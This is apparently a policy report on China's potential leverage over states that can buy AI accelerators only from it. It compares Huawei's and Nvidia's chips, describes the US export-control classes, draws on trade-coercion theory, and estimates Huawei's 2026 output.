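# China's leverage over partner states that depend on it for AI chips

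## AI chips, who makes them and who can buy only from China

Current artificial intelligence systems run on specialised processors called AI accelerators, or AI chips. American companies design most advanced accelerators, and the American government decides which foreign buyers may have them. China is the only other country that makes advanced accelerators at scale, so a government that Washington refuses to supply has few other suppliers. If it buys from China, the size and direction of its AI programme depend partly on what Beijing lets it have. In this report, China's partners are states on cooperative terms with it that buy, or want to buy, its AI chips or computing services.

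### What an accelerator does

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and producing each word of an answer means multiplying and adding billions of them. An ordinary processor does these calculations a few at a time, whereas an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, describes two core parts of an accelerator. The logic die is a piece of silicon that holds the arithmetic units. Next to it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) store the parameters and feed them to the die. Either part can limit the chip's performance, and fast arithmetic units sit idle if the memory cannot supply parameters quickly enough.

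A large AI model does not fit on one chip. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Huawei's best current chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to store one copy of the model.

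Training, the process that builds a model, needs far more. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, usually for weeks or months. The chips all work together and must keep exchanging results. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier (leading-edge) model requires tens of thousands of chips, and the time lost to communication grows with the number of chips. A buyer therefore needs both good chips and good networking, in one place at the same time.

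Inference, or running the finished model for users, is less demanding of hardware than training. An operator can run separate copies of the model on separate groups of chips, starting small and adding more as demand grows. Inference has two stages with different hardware needs. In prefill, the model processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters from memory as it goes, so memory speed matters most. A chip with modest arithmetic and decent memory can therefore perform respectably in decode but still be a poor choice for training. From here on, "advanced compute" means accelerators good enough, and linked in large enough numbers, to train or serve large current models.

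### The American and Chinese makers

Nvidia leads the market, and its American rival AMD sells competing chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own, and Peddie, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*, lists Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia and Microsoft's Maia among the alternatives. Few of these companies manufacture what they design. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats the American lead in AI chips as the joint product of a bloc of allies, with single suppliers at several points in the chain. American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so when Washington refuses a buyer, the refusal extends to such chips made in Taiwan.

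China's leading AI chip designer is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose accelerators are called Ascend. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make competing chips. SMIC is the main Chinese foundry, and CXMT is the main memory maker. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, relied on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Later chips rely much more on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with roughly 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation.

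The number of Chinese brands matters less to a foreign government than it seems to. A buyer that can choose between Huawei and Cambricon can use each one's offer to bargain with the other on price, but both companies answer to the Chinese government.

### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT with faster memory. The natural comparison for late 2026 is Nvidia's B300, from its Blackwell generation. The figures below come from Epoch AI, and the prices are its rough assumptions. Huawei has not published an authoritative price.

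| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at 4-bit precision (quadrillion operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Arithmetic per dollar (trillion operations per second) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times faster than Huawei's Ascend 950DT in raw computing speed. At 8-bit precision, the 950DT is only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* gives a smaller gap, with 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950-series chips equal to one Blackwell. The two figures probably differ because they use different numerical precisions and different Blackwell chips, but Huawei is well behind by either one. Epoch AI expects it to stay three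 to four years behind until at least 2030.

The table shows a smaller gap in memory, where Huawei's disadvantage in bandwidth is twofold rather than sevenfold. Bandwidth matters most in decode, the stage when a model generates its output. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports a decode result from December 2026 in which the Chinese developer MiniMax got 1,589 tokens (word fragments) per second from each 950DT. That is level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300. The comparison is between different models, and MiniMax's moves some of its working data out of HBM onto ordinary solid-state drives, so the result is partly due to the model's design. It is still good evidence that a buyer who mainly wants to serve a well-adapted model can do so competitively on Chinese hardware.

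Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its newest system connects up to 8,192 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI warns against comparing those numbers directly, because any chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, while traffic between distant chips in the Huawei system passes through shared links that may become congested. The Huawei system's performance depends heavily on software, where Huawei is years behind.

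Chinese chips trail Nvidia's most visibly in training. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. If DeepSeek, with Huawei's engineers close at hand, still prefers Nvidia for training, a foreign customer should expect more trouble training on Huawei's chips.

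### Who may buy American chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and has widened the rules, unevenly, ever since. Buyers now fall into roughly three classes. Those in most allied and friendly countries can buy without a licence. A second class must apply for one, including buyers in the countries that American regulations list in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to other users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting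 requirements. Buyers in the third class may formally apply too, but Washington will not grant them a licence. Many of them are in group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rules also apply by ownership, so a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates.

### Three degrees of dependence

A state that US export controls prevent from buying American AI chips does not necessarily depend on China. Sole-source dependence, in the strict sense, means that a buyer has no other supplier able to meet its need within a useful time. A national chip project that might deliver in the 2030s does not count as another supplier for a ministry that wants a data centre next year, nor does a smuggler with fifty chips for a laboratory that needs twenty thousand.

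The most dependent buyers have no source of AI chips but China. Others have a second source that is unreliable or unlawful, usually the grey market, where intermediaries resell chips by breaching or evading export controls. These buyers pay more, cannot count on the next shipment and get no help from the manufacturer, but they can manage for a while if China refuses to sell to them. The least dependent buyers can lawfully get enough American chips to replace the Chinese ones, even if the paperwork is slow.

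Russia is an intermediate case. It cannot lawfully buy new American accelerators, but it still relies mainly on older Nvidia chips and can seek more on the grey market. Malaysia has a real choice of suppliers, though that choice has been narrower since November 2026, when its own companies came under the licence requirement. Kazakhstan also has a choice, but only as long as Washington is willing to license its purchases.

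A state's placing can change with what it wants to do. A few hundred grey-market chips might be enough to run a good open model for a civil service, but frontier training requires tens of thousands, which are much harder to get. Smugglers bring Nvidia's most advanced chips into China only in what The Straits Times calls modest quantities, despite the country's money and long practice at evading export controls. A state could therefore have a usable second source of chips for inference but none for training. China might not meet the need for training chips either, given how its own laboratories train.

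No large state is known to run its AI programme wholly on Chinese chips, and China itself does not. Huawei is not currently pushing other countries to do so either. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company postponed its global rollout in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home. Complete dependence is a limiting case that is useful for working out what Beijing could do, but it describes no current partner well.

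### Chips, rented computing and models

A state can also depend on China for AI without owning Chinese chips, and the form of the dependence affects how much influence China gains. If a government has bought chips and relations sour, the seller can withhold further deliveries, spare parts or software updates, but the installed chips will keep working, at least for a time. The pressure therefore builds slowly and mostly affects the government's plans to add computing capacity.

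A supplier can apply pressure faster when the customer rents computing, because the work runs in a data centre that someone else operates, and the operator can end the service at once. The clearest recent example is American and involves AI models that users reach over the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A Chinese cloud company under orders from Beijing could cut off a partner's ministries in the same way.

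Companies could also get around the American chip rules by renting computing power, but Washington is closing that route. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. That is enough for a modest inference service but far too little for frontier training. If companies from arms-embargoed countries want more, they will find it harder to avoid Chinese clouds.

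Chinese models give Beijing the least leverage of the three, provided the user has a copy. Developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can download. According to Rhodium Group, these open-weight models are attractive partly because nobody can revoke access to them and they run on infrastructure the user controls. That infrastructure may well consist of Nvidia chips. The developer still has influence through what it trained into the model, and it can decline to publish the next one. A government that instead uses a Chinese model through the developer's servers depends on the developer for continued access.

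Most partner states are likely to want chips for running models (inference) rather than training them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little AI capability of their own can gain control over inference but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's in inference, so a partner with modest aims could find Chinese chips good enough for its AI programme.

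## How a sole supplier gains bargaining power

A state that can get AI chips only from China loses something valuable if China stops selling. Scholars of trade have long argued over whether such a loss lets the seller influence the buyer's decisions. The modern argument begins with the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*.

### How trade becomes influence

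Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade with its smaller neighbours. He accepted that both sides gained from it, but mutual gains can be unequal, as *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains in summarising his argument. Suppose a small country does half its trade with a large one, and that trade is 2% of the large country's total. If the trade stops, the small country has to replace half its markets and suppliers, while the large one is barely affected. The small country therefore has much more reason to avoid a quarrel.

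A sole supplier can gain bargaining power without anyone planning it. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) quotes Hirschman's view that such power relationships are "not necessarily brought about by any conscious policy at all". A partner state could come to depend on Huawei in the same way, by buying the only chips on offer year after year, without anyone in Beijing seeking influence.

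In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye examined the cost of replacing a supplier. The opening chapter, *Interdependence in World Politics*, distinguishes two kinds of exposure. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before a government changes its policies in response. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the government has done what it can. Two countries may import the same share of their oil and suffer equally at first when the price jumps, but the one that can switch to a cheaper alternative is less vulnerable.

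China can keep up pressure on a state by withholding AI chips only while that state has no other supplier. If Huawei stopped deliveries to two states, both might be left with half-built data centres. A year later, one of them might have an American licence and a shipment of Nvidia chips, while the other was still trying to find smuggled chips and so remained under pressure from China.

Recent research supports part of Hirschman's argument. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a test of his predictions by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy. They also found that countries negotiate more with each other when one gains power over the other. This is limited evidence of leverage, because a government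 can negotiate often and concede little.

### Denying access and gathering information

Hirschman was mainly concerned with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks, such as those that carry payments or internet traffic around the world. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

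To cut another country off from a hub, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the order. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could monitor international bank messages and shut countries out of the messaging system. American agencies could also obtain information from internet companies, but the United States had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut another country off.

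A partner that buys chips outright depends on its supplier in the older, two-country way. Farrell and Newman's argument fits rented computing better, since many foreign customers may send their work through the same Chinese cloud company. But a company that only sells hardware still learns from its orders how big a partner's programme is and when the partner plans to expand it, and requests for technical help may reveal what the chips are used for. Britain had a comparable advantage in an earlier period of globalisation, when its military planners could see where strategic goods were going because the country was at the centre of trade, finance and insurance.

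Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Knowing how many spare chips a buyer has, and when the buyer will run short, gives a supplier such an advantage because it can better judge how much to ask for and when.

### How much the supplier can ask for

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns Hirschman's idea into a formal model. A powerful country (the "hegemon") asks a foreign government or company to do something it would rather not do, and threatens to withhold supply if it refuses. The target complies only if doing so would harm it less than losing the supply. The hegemon can therefore extract no more than the target would lose from a cutoff.

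A supplier can increase its power over a partner in two ways. It can make the relationship more attractive, for instance by selling good chips cheaply, or it can make the partner's alternatives worse. An exclusive contract could do both if China offered a discount to a partner that agreed not to buy Nvidia chips or fund its own chip industry.

A supplier can threaten to withhold more than chips. Clayton and colleagues emphasize joint threats, in which a target that refuses one demand loses several things at once. Their example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans with trade, so a borrower that defaults also risks its trade with China. In a related paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), they estimate from 2019 data that almost all of China's power over other countries comes from manufactured goods. For many partners, then, AI chips would add to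 leverage that China already has.

Pressure on one buyer can also affect others. When the United States pressed European governments to reject Huawei's 5G equipment, it made that equipment less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure directly, because a telecommunications standard is more valuable the more people use it. The software for AI chips is similar. Each partner that adopts CANN, the software for Huawei's chips, gives programmers another reason to support it, which makes Huawei's chips a better choice for the next buyer.

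Wagner argues that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence, because the stronger side can use its advantage to get a better price instead. Suppose a partner would pay up to $500 million for a shipment of chips that China could sell elsewhere for $200 million. If China charges the full $500 million, the partner gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to make concessions to save it. If China charges $350 million, the partner gains $150 million and would accept a political demand that cost it up to that amount. But China could instead raise the price by $150 million, so it does better by asking for the concession only if the concession is worth more to China than it costs the partner.

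The two accounts are compatible. The partner's dependence limits how much it will give up in total, and Wagner's condition determines whether China takes money or political concessions. Clayton and colleagues similarly write that a hegemon gains from the difference between what a target loses from an action and how much the hegemon values it.

Beijing could more easily get a partner to promise not to build one particular military system than to hold back its entire AI programme. The partner might give up little by making the narrower promise, which might still be worth a great deal to China. Holding back the entire programme would take away most of what the partner wanted the chips for. China could also slow the programme without the partner's agreement by shipping fewer chips.

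### What a cutoff costs

Trade economists can roughly estimate the buyer's loss by treating suppliers as imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, written here as *s*, measures how easily a buyer can switch between them. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the buyer's purchases from the first fall by about *s*% relative to its purchases from the second. The products are nearly interchangeable when *s* is high and become poor replacements for each other as *s* falls towards 1.

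Let *P* be the buyer's cost for a unit of computing, taking all its suppliers together. In the standard model, *P* raised to the power (1 − *s*) is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's term is the same fraction of the sum as its share of the buyer's spending. If a supplier with share *w* stops selling, its term disappears and the sum shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its old size. Solving for *P* shows that the cost of computing is multiplied by

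(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*s* − 1)).

Clayton and colleagues use this expression in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* for the price rise a country faces when a hegemon withholds its goods. The table uses *s* = 3, chosen for illustration, and *s* = 6, their benchmark for goods in general.

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplied by (*s* = 3) | Computing the old budget buys (*s* = 3) | Cost multiplied by (*s* = 6) |
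|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 71% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 2.5 |

Costs rise even though another supplier remains, because the buyer must now use that supplier's products for everything, including where they are the worse choice. The size of the increase depends heavily on *s*. Clayton and colleagues use a value of 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are scarce. At that value, losing a supplier with a 90% share would multiply the cost by about 19. The right value for AI chips probably varies with the task. Moving a finished model to different chips is usually easier than moving a large training run, so *s* should be higher for inference.

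The table also shows why even a small second source matters a lot. With *s* = 3, a buyer that gets 1% of its computing from elsewhere would see its costs rise tenfold if China stopped selling. If the other source supplies 10%, costs would rise only about threefold. Expanding it from 10% to 50% takes much more effort and lowers the multiplier only from 3.2 to 1.4. The buyer also doesn't become dependent on the new supplier, since losing a source with a 10% share would raise its costs by only about 5%.

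Russia, for example, developed its own system for messages between banks and reduced its reliance on Western finance after the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014. An earlier version of the same paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), estimates that these changes had roughly halved the American-led coalition's financial power over Russia by 2021.

For AI chips, however, the formula can overstate the usefulness of a second source, because it assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. A buyer that spends 90% of its budget on Chinese chips and 10% on smuggled Nvidia ones would have to buy ten times as many smuggled chips after a Chinese cutoff to get the 32% shown in the table. Smugglers may be unable to find that many, and would probably charge a desperate customer more.

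The formula can also make a buyer look more dependent than it is. If a state buys only Chinese chips but could quickly get an American licence, *w* = 100% and the formula gives an infinite cost, even though the state could switch suppliers. A licence it has never used may protect it better than a small, steady supply of smuggled chips that cannot grow.

The model describes the medium run, after the buyer has rearranged its purchases, and leaves out the time needed to build new capacity, so the first months of a cutoff could be much worse than its estimates. The multiplier also applies only to the cost of computing, so even a tenfold rise gives the supplier little leverage if computing is a small part of the buyer's economy.

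### Five conditions for leverage

The threat of a cutoff changes what a partner does only if five conditions hold. The partner must need the chips and be unable to replace them in time. It must believe that China will carry out the threat and that giving in will restore supply. Losing the chips must also be worse for it than complying.

A partner's need for Chinese chips depends on what it has built with them. A government that uses a language model to answer tax questions can go back to telephone lines, but one that has reorganised its intelligence analysis around AI would find it much harder to revert. The partner's need is therefore likely to grow as its AI programme succeeds. Installed chips keep running for a time after supplies stop, so a partner that is content with its existing computing capacity can resist Chinese pressure for longer than one that has promised a rapid expansion.

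Whether a partner can replace the chips in time depends on its deadline, so a ministry that can wait two years has more options than an army at war. As Wagner points out, impatience weakens a bargainer just as need does, and the side with less need may still be the more impatient. If Beijing wants a partner's support before a particular vote, the partner can gain by stalling. China's leverage over partners that mainly want inference looks weakest on replacement, because a small second source of chips may be enough.

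Whether a threat to withhold chips is believable depends largely on how much China would lose by carrying it out. At present, it would lose almost no sales, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home and could sell the withheld chips to Chinese buyers instead. That would change if Chinese factories began to produce more chips than the home market would buy.

Damage to China's reputation could hurt it more. Other buyers would see what had happened and look for alternatives. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country ends up abandoning the hegemon's product, an extreme result presented as an illustration. The danger to China is greatest among buyers that can still choose Nvidia. A state under an American arms embargo might be just as alarmed but would have no other supplier.

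The partner may also be able to retaliate. China would have to be careful with a state, such as Russia, that sells it oil, gas or arms, or that controls a route it needs. A partner with nothing China wants lacks this protection. Keohane and Nye add that economic pressure can provoke a military response, as it did from Japan in 1941.

A partner also has to consider whether giving in would bring the chips back. If it expects a new demand after every concession, it has little reason to make the first one. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because other countries then feel safer depending on it. China's chip shortage also weakens its position, because a partner gains little from even an honest promise to resume deliveries if Huawei has no chips to spare.

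Besides having to carry out the demand, a government that publicly gives in to a supplier looks weak to its voters and rivals, and it may expect other suppliers to try the same thing. Accepting the demand in private does the government less damage, so both sides have a reason to keep it quiet.

### Threats, delays and unspoken influence

The simplest way for Beijing to use its leverage is to threaten the partner explicitly, saying what it wants and what will happen if the partner refuses. It could also threaten a company, such as a data centre operator. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), another paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, explains that a company considers only its own costs, so it may agree to something that is bad for its country. A government is harder to coerce, but it can get companies to cooperate that the coercing state could not easily pressure directly.

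Quiet delay is a less confrontational way for China to apply pressure. It can take longer than usual to grant an export licence, let a shipment slip by a quarter, or have engineers respond slowly to a request for help. China can deny that anything is wrong, and the present chip shortage makes the denial plausible. However, the partner may then mistake the delay for an ordinary supply problem and not realise that China wants something.

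In anticipatory compliance, officials in the partner state avoid decisions they expect would annoy Beijing and might endanger the next chip delivery, without China having to do anything. They might, for example, decide against a joint project with an American laboratory before anyone proposes it.

Over time, dependence can also change what the partner state wants. Its engineers learn to program Huawei's chips, local companies make money installing them, and officials build careers on cooperation with China. All of them then have their own reasons to argue for staying close to Beijing. Eventually the government may favour policies that suit China without being pressured to.

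Even explicit threats are hard to count. As Clayton and colleagues note in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, the most powerful threats never have to be carried out, because the targets comply. A list of actual cutoffs will therefore overrepresent threats that failed. To get around this, they used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for discussion of measures that governments had threatened but not taken. Governments publish nothing as candid about their own dealings, and the method cannot find a threat that nobody has mentioned.

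Anticipatory compliance and gradual change are even harder to detect because they leave no record of a demand or refusal. To identify them, a researcher would have to know what the partner would have done if it had another source of chips. China's partners are already on good terms with it and would often have taken its side anyway. Not every friendly decision results from chip dependence, but China may have influence even if nobody has seen it make a threat.

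A sudden change in supply is a better test of whether dependence restrains a state. If Washington began to license chips for a state that relied on Huawei, and the state soon revived projects it had dropped to avoid offending Beijing, the timing would suggest that dependence had been holding it back. A quiet delay in deliveries is easier to check, because researchers can see whether other foreign customers received the same product on time. There is little to study so far because Huawei has kept most of its chips in China.

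## How many chips China can export and what that does to a partner's pace

Huawei sells few AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for its customers at home. A partner's AI programme can grow only as fast as its chips arrive, which depends on how many chips China makes, how many Chinese companies are supplied first, and who gets the rest.

### Memory, old machines and wasted silicon

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Making it requires stacking thin memory dies and wiring them together vertically, which is difficult. China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in volume, so Huawei has relied largely on foreign memory. Washington announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung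 shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, and that China collected about 13 million in all. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

Huawei has partly got round the shortage with the 950PR, a chip that does not need HBM. Epoch AI concludes that it probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed is tolerable for processing a prompt (prefill) but a serious handicap for generating a response (decode).

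The processors are also hard to make. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older ones, and each extra pass takes time and adds cost and risk. Many of the finished dies do not work. The yield, which is the proportion that do, falls exponentially as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would.

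That probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950, even though the chip does less arithmetic on paper than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei cut each to about 400 for the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, the change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, and more of the smaller dies fit on each wafer.

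If Huawei had unlimited memory, the foundries could make far more chips than they do now. Patel and colleagues estimated that the foundries could supply enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But those dies would take capacity away from phone processors. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong admitted China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phones and AI chips. More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal until it had to choose between making AI chips and phone processors.

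### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this on how much memory of each kind Huawei could get and how many chips that memory would supply. Because the chips differ in speed, it also converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The last column below splits Epoch AI's total by counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the remainder to the 910C.

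| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Leftover foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based them on a jump in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming that the excess came from smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result speculative.

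A second calculation leaves out the foreign stockpile and smuggling. Epoch AI assumes CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's memory at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. On these assumptions, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents.

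The 1% figure covers only chips with Chinese-made HBM. It omits the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 output and could also use only Chinese memory. Adding the 950PR to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei also compares slightly better for a buyer that mainly wants to run models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM will be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic.

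China's memory industry should be much larger by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Even that would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output. A partner's prospects depend more on that growth than on whether Huawei catches up with Nvidia.

### Why the published figures disagree

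The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) argues that Huawei is too weak a competitor to justify loosening American export controls. It gives a median case and an aggressive one.

| Estimate | Chips made in 2025 | Chips made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
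| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1,000,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

The Council described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI later adopted the same number as its ordinary estimate. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and their count for 2025 includes chips built from them. The Council knew of these dies but treated them as a source of uncertainty and based its median case on lower figures from people familiar with Huawei's plans.

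The two estimates for 2026 differ mainly because only Epoch AI's includes Huawei's 950PR. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models or large-scale inference, so they tied Huawei's output to its supply of HBM. Huawei then built the 950PR around slower memory. Without that chip, Epoch AI's total falls to 750,000, within Patel and colleagues' limit of 1 million.

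Figures also differ in whether they count chips or dies. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so mistaking dies for chips would double the estimate of Huawei's output.

These disagreements matter less for the comparison with Nvidia. In the Council's aggressive case, Huawei's computing output is about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and the median case is lower. For a partner, though, the difference between 1 million chips and 2 million could determine whether any are left to export.

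Huawei's own claims sound much stronger, mostly because they concern system performance and market share in China rather than how many chips it can make. Zhang (2025) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 system would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming NVL144. It would use about 114 times as many chips. Xu has since said that Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the sales Huawei can track. That is plausible even with low output, because Nvidia can sell so little there. Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200, an older chip, to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Huxiu.

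Huawei's expected revenue is a better check on the estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Huxiu gives a price of about 60,000 yuan for the 950PR at the start of the year, or somewhat more than $8,000. The match is rough because the other chips have different prices, but it suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is roughly the right size.

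### The queue at home

Chinese buyers could absorb all of this output. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026. Huxiu, citing Reuters, says that quotes for the 950DT had risen 20% to 50% in two months and that the 950PR had passed 80,000 yuan. Rising memory costs account for much of the increase.

One customer could take a large part of the best chips. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 950DTs, half of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the order at $2.56 billion. Huawei will probably deliver many of these chips after 2026. Xu said at a press session in autumn 2026 that volume supply of the large 950DT systems would start only around the turn of the year (transcribed in Mu, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, 2026).

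Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm, forecast much higher demand at the same session. Liao expects China to have six or seven frontier laboratories within two years, each training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and considers clusters of roughly 200,000 chips suitable for that training. Seven such clusters would need 1.4 million chips, nearly all of Huawei's 2026 output, not counting the chips needed to serve users. Huawei benefits if customers believe they need clusters this large, so the forecast deserves some caution.

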